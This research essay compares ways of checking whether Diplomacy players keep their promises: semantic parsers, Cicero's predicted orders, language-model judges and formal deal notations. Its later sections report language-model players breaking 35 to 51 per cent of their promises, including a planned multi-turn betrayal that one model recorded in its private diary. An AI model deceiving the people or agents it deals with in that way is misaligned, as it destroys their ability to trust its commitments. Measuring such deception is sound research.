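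England's message about Sweden is partly a suggestion and partly an offer. The offer is "I will support you there," and England would be bound by it once Germany replied "Sure." Germany's commitment is less explicit, since England said only what Germany could gain by being in Sweden. Most players would probably still expect Germany to move there, because England's support is useless otherwise. So the rule gives a sensible result for Germany here, but it doesn't account for which part of the message Germany accepted.

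Conditional promises are another problem. Italy's reply to Turkey, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged", commits Italy to nothing if Serbia is not dislodged. The message was parsed incorrectly, but even a perfect parse would not have been enough, because the formula for the check cannot represent a condition. AMR can, with its :condition role, so a program could wait to see whether the condition came true before testing the order.

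### Two truthful messages about Burgundy and London

Players in the 2024 games marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral. Wongkamjan and colleagues quote two messages that their senders marked as true but then contradicted with their orders.

In the first, Germany asked France, "Also, can we keep Burgundy clear?" France replied, "Yes, we can do that," but then moved into Burgundy. Taken literally, Germany asked whether it was possible to leave Burgundy empty, and France said it was. Bonial and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when a commander asked a robot, "can you go around and take a photo behind the tv". They treated it as a polite command because the commander's next words were "please and thank you". Germany did not add a "please", but it had no reason to doubt that France was able to stay out of Burgundy. The natural reading is therefore a request and an acceptance,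 which makes France's reply a promise.

In the second, Germany said that it would try to move to the English Channel and added, "It might help you hold London." England answered, "Yeah I am holding London," then moved its army from London to Edinburgh. The army could only get there by convoy, which requires a matching order from a fleet, so England is unlikely to have ordered the move by mistake.

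It is much less clear that England had promised anything. Germany had not asked England to hold London, and holding it would mainly have benefited England. Germany may have been glad to hear that the army was staying there, since an army in London can also cross the sea and attack. But judging by the words alone, England was describing its plan.

Dialogue-AMR alone would not settle either case. France's reply would probably be parsed as an acceptance and England's as an assertion, so neither parse would have promise-SA at its root. A program would need the preceding message to work out that France's acceptance created an obligation.

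### Lying, changing one's mind and breaking a promise

Wongkamjan and colleagues use the two messages to show that players' own labels are not always correct. They also say that players sometimes send an honest message and later decide to break their word, in which case the label was correct. Senders label each message when they send it, so the label can't reflect a later change of mind.

Suppose Germany says that it will move to Sweden. Lying depends on what Germany intends at that moment, and breaking a promise depends on what it has undertaken and what it then orders:

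| What happens | Lied? | Changed its mind? | Broke a promise? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany promises the move, means it, and later orders another | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Germany promises the move, never means it, and orders another | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Germany promises the move, does not mean it, but orders it after all | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Germany states a plan, means it, and later orders another | No | Yes | No | 1 |

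The check returns 1 for both France and England, even though France belongs in the first row and England probably in the last if the players labelled their messages honestly.

The players' initial intents could help separate the first two rows. If France had already planned to enter Burgundy before promising to stay out, the "true" label on its promise would look doubtful. The published examples do not include these intents.

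### How far people agree

Two of the Dialogue-AMR authors independently annotated 290 utterances from the robot conversations, and their graphs agreed at 86.6 per cent. That is encouraging, but the figure covers the whole graph, and much of the dialogue consists of stock phrases such as "executing" and "sent". Diplomacy players have more reason than these speakers to be vague about their commitments.

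In the 2024 games, senders and experts labelled only three of the same messages as lies. They agreed on nearly 95 per cent of messages, but only because both labelled almost every message honest. The kappa between their labels is about 0.05, barely better than chance.

Senders know what they intended and experts have to infer it, so the two groups were partly judging different things, and this result does not show that people disagree about promises. To measure agreement on commitments, researchers could give several experienced players the same conversations, without the orders, and ask which messages obliged the sender to do something. Wongkamjan and colleagues report no such test, and do not say how often their experts agreed with each other.

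### The listener's reliance

A good objection to sorting messages by their force is that a wasted support order hurts England just as much whether Germany promised the move or only mentioned it. Wongkamjan and colleagues count unannounced changes of plan as deception for this reason. Their definition may well be the most useful one for a player deciding how far to trust Germany, since an ally who keeps changing plans without warning is a bad ally even if they never lie.

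But how far a listener can reasonably rely on a message depends on how firmly it commits the sender. England would be rash to commit a fleet just because Germany said it "could" move to Sweden. A listener also can't reasonably rely on a message once the sender has retracted it. If Germany writes, "Change of plan, I need the fleet in Denmark," before the deadline, England can still change its own order. The formula for the check leaves out this second message, so the check still flags the first.

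Players who renegotiate honestly have the same problem. If Germany agrees with England to send its fleet to Sweden and they later settle on Denmark instead, Germany's final orders must omit at least one of the agreed moves. Germany would then be flagged even for doing what England wanted. DAIDE avoids this by letting the later agreement take precedence.

A stricter check would count a broken promise only if four things were true:

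- The message committed the sender to the action.
- Any condition attached to it came true.
- No later message to the same player withdrew or replaced it.
- The action is missing from the final orders.

Researchers could still count abandoned plans, but separately from broken promises. Burgundy would then count as a broken promise, and London most likely as a change of plan that England failed to mention.

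## Comparing messages with orders without a formal parse

The broken-commitment check depends on a parser, so the parser's mistakes affect its results. Researchers have also compared messages with orders without translating each message into AMR or DAIDE. Meta trained a model to predict which orders a conversation would lead to. Other teams used language models to identify what players had agreed to and whether they had done it. The organisers of one computer tournament avoided the need to parse English by making the programs negotiate in a formal notation.

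### Cicero's predicted orders

Cicero had to learn how people put planned orders into words, so Meta needed human messages paired with the orders they implied. Its collection held nearly 13 million messages, about 1,450 times as many as the Diplomacy-AMR corpus and far too many to annotate by hand. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) calls the implied orders a message's intent and defines it as what the sender and recipient would most likely do if neither wrote another message. This differs from a player's initial intent, which dates from before the negotiation.

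The obvious label for a message was whatever the two players went on to order. But the sender might have been lying, or a later message might have changed the plan. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how the team got round both problems:

1. They trained a model on human games to predict a player's orders from the board, the earlier orders and the conversation.
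2. They removed turns on which the player had probably lied. To find these, they used another model to estimate how likely somebody was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores.
3. To label a message, they cut the conversation off just after it and added two invented messages, one from each player, reading "I've entered those orders."
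4. They took the orders that the model then predicted for both players as the label.

To test the labels, the team wrote out by hand the orders in 194 messages. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", they wrote A MUN - BUR. They then counted how often the predictions contained the handwritten orders:

| Version of the model | Predictions containing the right orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
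| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Invented agreement added | 93% |
| Probable lies removed from the training data | 97% |

With 194 messages, the 95 per cent interval for the last figure, 97 per cent, is about 93 to 99. Wongkamjan and colleagues give no comparable figure for their parser, but 97 per cent is impressive for a task that includes working out which unit a player means. The model has an advantage because its input includes the board and the earlier conversation.

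However, the test penalises missing orders but not surplus ones, and the model always predicts an order for every unit of both players, even for a message like "Brewing Lagers?" In a sample that Brown and colleagues print, Turkey asks Austria to support its fleet into the Ionian Sea. Only two of the label's nine orders for the current turn concern the request. The other seven, such as an Austrian army's move from Vienna to Galicia, are the model's predictions about the rest of the turn. If a program treated all nine as commitments, it would flag players for changing plans they had never mentioned.

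The invented agreement is also a problem for checking promises. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, England asks whether France wants the fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. In the label, England gives the support and the French unit in Belgium holds. France actually answers, "No, BEL is moving to HOL". The label is right for training Cicero on what the question means, but a program that used it to check promises would count France as breaking an agreement it had refused.

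An intent is a set of orders with no record of who proposed them, who agreed or whether anyone made a promise. England's offer about Sweden would have the same intent if Germany had asked for the support. A promise to stay out of Burgundy would appear only as the absence of an order to go there. Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents that could cover just some of the orders or include a tone, but these were harder to annotate and harder for Cicero's planning module to choose.

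A player can also distort this kind of prediction by lying. Brown and colleagues describe a model, trained to imitate human play, that put the chance of England convoying an army to Norway at about 94 per cent. When Russia thanked England for a nonexistent agreement to convoy the army to Belgium instead, the model put the chance of that convoy at 85 per cent. Players in human games seldom thank each other for agreements that don't exist, so the model had learned to treat such thanks as evidence. Cicero's planning stage corrects for this, but a program that relied on the predictions alone could wrongly conclude that England had promised the convoy to Belgium.

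Before sending a message, Cicero compares it with its planned orders. It estimates how likely those orders would seem with and without the message, and discards the message if it makes them noticeably less likely. On the 1,013 messages used to calibrate this filter, 20 of which contradicted the plan, it caught 65 per cent of the contradictions and discarded 24 per cent of the other messages. That is about 13 correct rejections and 238 wrong ones, a precision of 5 per cent. The false alarms do little harm because Cicero can write another message, but the filter is too imprecise to use for accusing a player of lying.

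### Language models as judges

A language model can read the messages and orders together and judge them in one step. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six language models play Diplomacy against each other and used a model to annotate 1,864 of their messages. In one prompt, they asked the annotating model to list the proposals in a message. In another, they gave it the conversation between two players and the orders both then submitted, and asked whether the recipient accepted each proposal, and why.

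Players' acceptance rates ranged from 37 per cent for proposals by GPT-4o to 67 per cent for those by o1. Team members annotated a sample and agreed with the judge on 95.31 per cent of acceptances, which is consistent with 61 of 64 proposals (95 per cent interval 87 to 98). This is well above the roughly half to two thirds that a judge would get right by always giving the same answer.

It is less clear which model the result applies to. Yao and colleagues name Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge in their main text and in the comparison with people, but they name o1 where they describe the measures. If o1 produced the published acceptance rates, it judged games it had played in and gave itself the highest score.

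The judge also confuses accepting a proposal with carrying it out. The paper defines acceptance as agreeing to a proposal, or at least not contesting it, in a later message, but the judge's input also includes the orders. In the worked example, Austria suggests that the two countries coordinate, with Germany securing the north. Germany replies by asking for support into Silesia, and Austria agrees. The judge labels Austria's proposal as not accepted and cites Germany's orders as evidence. By the same reasoning, if Germany had agreed to the proposal and then broken its promise, the judge would have counted that as a refusal.

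The judge's explanation also omits a mistake by Austria that a simple program with a map would have detected. The turn is Spring 1901, when no Austrian unit borders Silesia, so Austria could not have given the support it promised.

Duffy and colleagues use two GPT-4o judges to assess agreement and fulfilment separately. One finds promises in the messages sent by France, the country whose model they were testing. Its prompt counts even phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements. The other compares those promises with France's next orders, and its prompt also covers indirect violations, such as supporting someone else's attack.

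Over eight games each, four models broke between 35.2 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 per cent (Kimi K2) of their promises. The rates of about 1 per cent in the games with Cicero are not directly comparable, because they were shares of all messages rather than of promises.

Duffy and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They ran their judge, GPT-4o, on 50 messages at three randomness settings, and its answers agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.5. This shows only moderate consistency and doesn't measure accuracy.

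The models broke 66 to 76 per cent of their promises of support, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises of neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models make promises they can easily keep and break those that limit their freedom. But some of the apparent betrayals may be mistakes in writing orders. The printed prompt for writing orders lists a player's own legal moves but not the legal supports for other players' units, which the model has to work out. If it keeps writing an invalid order, the program substitutes a hold. A model that tried to give the promised support but got the notation wrong would therefore appear to have broken its promise. Checking the models' first attempts at orders would show how often this happened.

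The same software produces better evidence of intent than the messages alone. After negotiating, each model writes a private summary that includes the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to fulfil them. Accuracy helps the model because it won't see the full conversation again when it writes its orders. If Germany's summary said that it had agreed to move to Sweden but would attack Norway, this would be strong evidence that Germany had lied rather than changed its mind. The summaries are in free English, though, so a person or a program still has to interpret them, and the published betrayal rates do not use them.

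The private notes can also reveal betrayals that unfold over several turns. In Fall 1906, Kimi K2, playing France, offered Italy peace if Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded in Spring 1908, and a diary entry explained the plan. The second judge would have missed this because it checks only the next set of orders.

Some annotation by language models doesn't involve orders. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) asked models eight yes-or-no questions about each message, including whether it discussed plans or thoughts about a move. Other questions covered apologies, compliments and news about third parties. Three co-authors labelled 128 messages for comparison. Their agreement with each other was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and is more reliable than kappa when one answer is much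 more common than the other.

On average, the models agreed moderately with these experts, but more than crowd workers did. The best was Qwen3 8B, a small open model, prompted with both instructions and examples. Apologies and compliments were easy to identify, and agreement on the label for moves was about average. Li and colleagues then labelled a large set of webDiplomacy games and found that players who discussed moves more also tended to gain more supply centres that year (correlation 0.24).

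These labels cannot show whether a player kept a promise, because they do not record which move was discussed or whether the player committed to it. "I'll move to Sweden" and "I could move to Sweden" would both count as discussing a move. The labels could help in choosing which messages to parse, particularly since about half of the Diplomacy-AMR corpus has empty graphs.

### Agreements that are formal from the start

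If players negotiate in a formal notation, there is nothing to parse. Tan (2019), in *Agent Madoff*, describes BANDANA, a framework for negotiating Diplomacy programs, and an entry for a 2017 competition that used it. A BANDANA deal consists of order commitments and demilitarised zones, in these forms:

```
order commitment   = (year, season, order)
demilitarised zone = (year, season, powers, provinces)
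```

With ordinary order notation inside, England's offer to Germany would be:

```
(1902, Spring, F SKA - SWE)
(1902, Spring, F NWY S F SKA - SWE)
```

An agreement between France and Germany to keep Burgundy clear in Spring 1902 would be written as (1902, Spring, {France, Germany}, {Burgundy}). Unlike a basic DAIDE demilitarised zone, it includes a date, so a program can check the right turn. The powers involved accept or reject each deal, so the record also shows who agreed to what, which Cicero's intents do not.

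In the competition, programs could not break their deals, which made it impossible to study betrayal. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of their program, and a standard module chose the orders and always obeyed the agreements. A program that had agreed to move a unit from Belgium to Holland could not then agree to move it to Picardy.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), agents made contracts about joint plans, and some then broke them. Groups of agents that kept their contracts were vulnerable to those that didn't, but the contract breakers lost most of their advantage when the others punished them. In such a game, a program can identify a broken contract by comparing it directly with the agent's orders, without interpreting a message.

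BANDANA doesn't allow free English, so it can't represent England's remark that Germany "can" take St Petersburg, or an excuse, a hint or an alliance without specific orders. Results from BANDANA games show when programs break agreements, but they can't show how people or language models mislead each other in conversation.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What people can inspect | Repeatability | Coverage | Main cost | Dependence on a model |
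|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMR or DAIDE parser | A graph or string for each message | Good if the parser stays the same | Messages with a game action that the notation can express | Expert annotation | The model reads the message, and a fixed rule compares it with the orders |
| Cicero's predicted orders | Full sets of orders, with no link to particular words | Good if the model stays the same and always picks its likeliest answer | Every message, including those with no action | Training on tens of thousands of games | The model both interprets the message and guesses the unmentioned orders |
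| Language model as judge | A verdict and a written reason | Moderate in the GPT-4o test | Any promise that the prompt can describe | A charge for each use | The model makes every decision |
| Formal deals | The deal itself | Exact | Only agreements that the notation allows | Building the game around the notation | None |

The best argument for explicit parsing is that people can find and correct its mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues replaced 20 wrong logical forms and measured the effect on CTRL-D. A judge's written reason is harder to use this way because it may sound convincing and still omit something decisive, as the explanation about Silesia did.

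Predicted orders are best suited to very large collections, especially when messages depend on the map or on earlier messages. A researcher could make them more useful for checking promises by comparing the predictions with and without a message. The orders that become much more likely when the message is included are probably the ones it is about. This would leave fewer irrelevant orders, but it would not distinguish a promise from a suggestion.

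The case for using language models as judges is strongest when no single order matches the promise. They can assess whether France stayed neutral, or whether it helped somebody else attack an ally, without a separate rule for each possibility. They also take little work to set up, because nobody has to annotate thousands of messages. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of testing a model over 20 games at $15 to $250, depending on the model, though they do not separate the cost of judging. Their results for GPT-4o and CTRL-D's results for its Llama baselines are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

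Formal deals are the best choice when researchers control the game and want to know when programs break agreements. They don't help with games that people have already played in English.

### Having a language model write checkable orders

A language model could also do the reading while an ordinary program does the comparison. The model would receive the conversation and the map, but not the orders. It would then fill in a record for each commitment, with the order in DAIDE. For Austria's promise about Silesia, the record might be:

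```
From:      Austria
To:        Germany
Words:     "I'll support your move into SIL"
Force:     promise
Turn:      SPR 1901
Condition: none
Order:     (AUS AMY VIE) SUP (GER AMY BER) MTO SIL
```

A parser such as daidepp could check that the order is well formed, and a second test would show that Vienna doesn't border Silesia. The program should then pass the record to a person instead of deleting it, because either the model has chosen the wrong unit or, as in this case, Austria has mistakenly promised something impossible.

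The program would apply the broken-commitment check to legal orders, with a separate rule for promises to stay out of a province. The model would not see the orders, so it could not mistake a broken promise for a refusal, as the SPIN-Bench method can. Keeping the sender's words in the record would let readers see where each order came from and let other researchers repeat the comparison after the original model was no longer available.

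The fixed format would not stop the model from writing "Denmark" for "Sweden". Requiring an order for every message could encourage errors, so the model would need ways to record that there was no commitment or that the unit was unclear. The model could also label a plan as a promise, and checking its output against the grammar and the map would not catch that mistake.

Researchers would therefore still have to compare the records with human labels, ideally from experienced players who had not seen the orders either. They would need far more than the 194 messages that Meta used, because at the broken-commitment check's false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a sample of that size would contain less than one false alarm on average.
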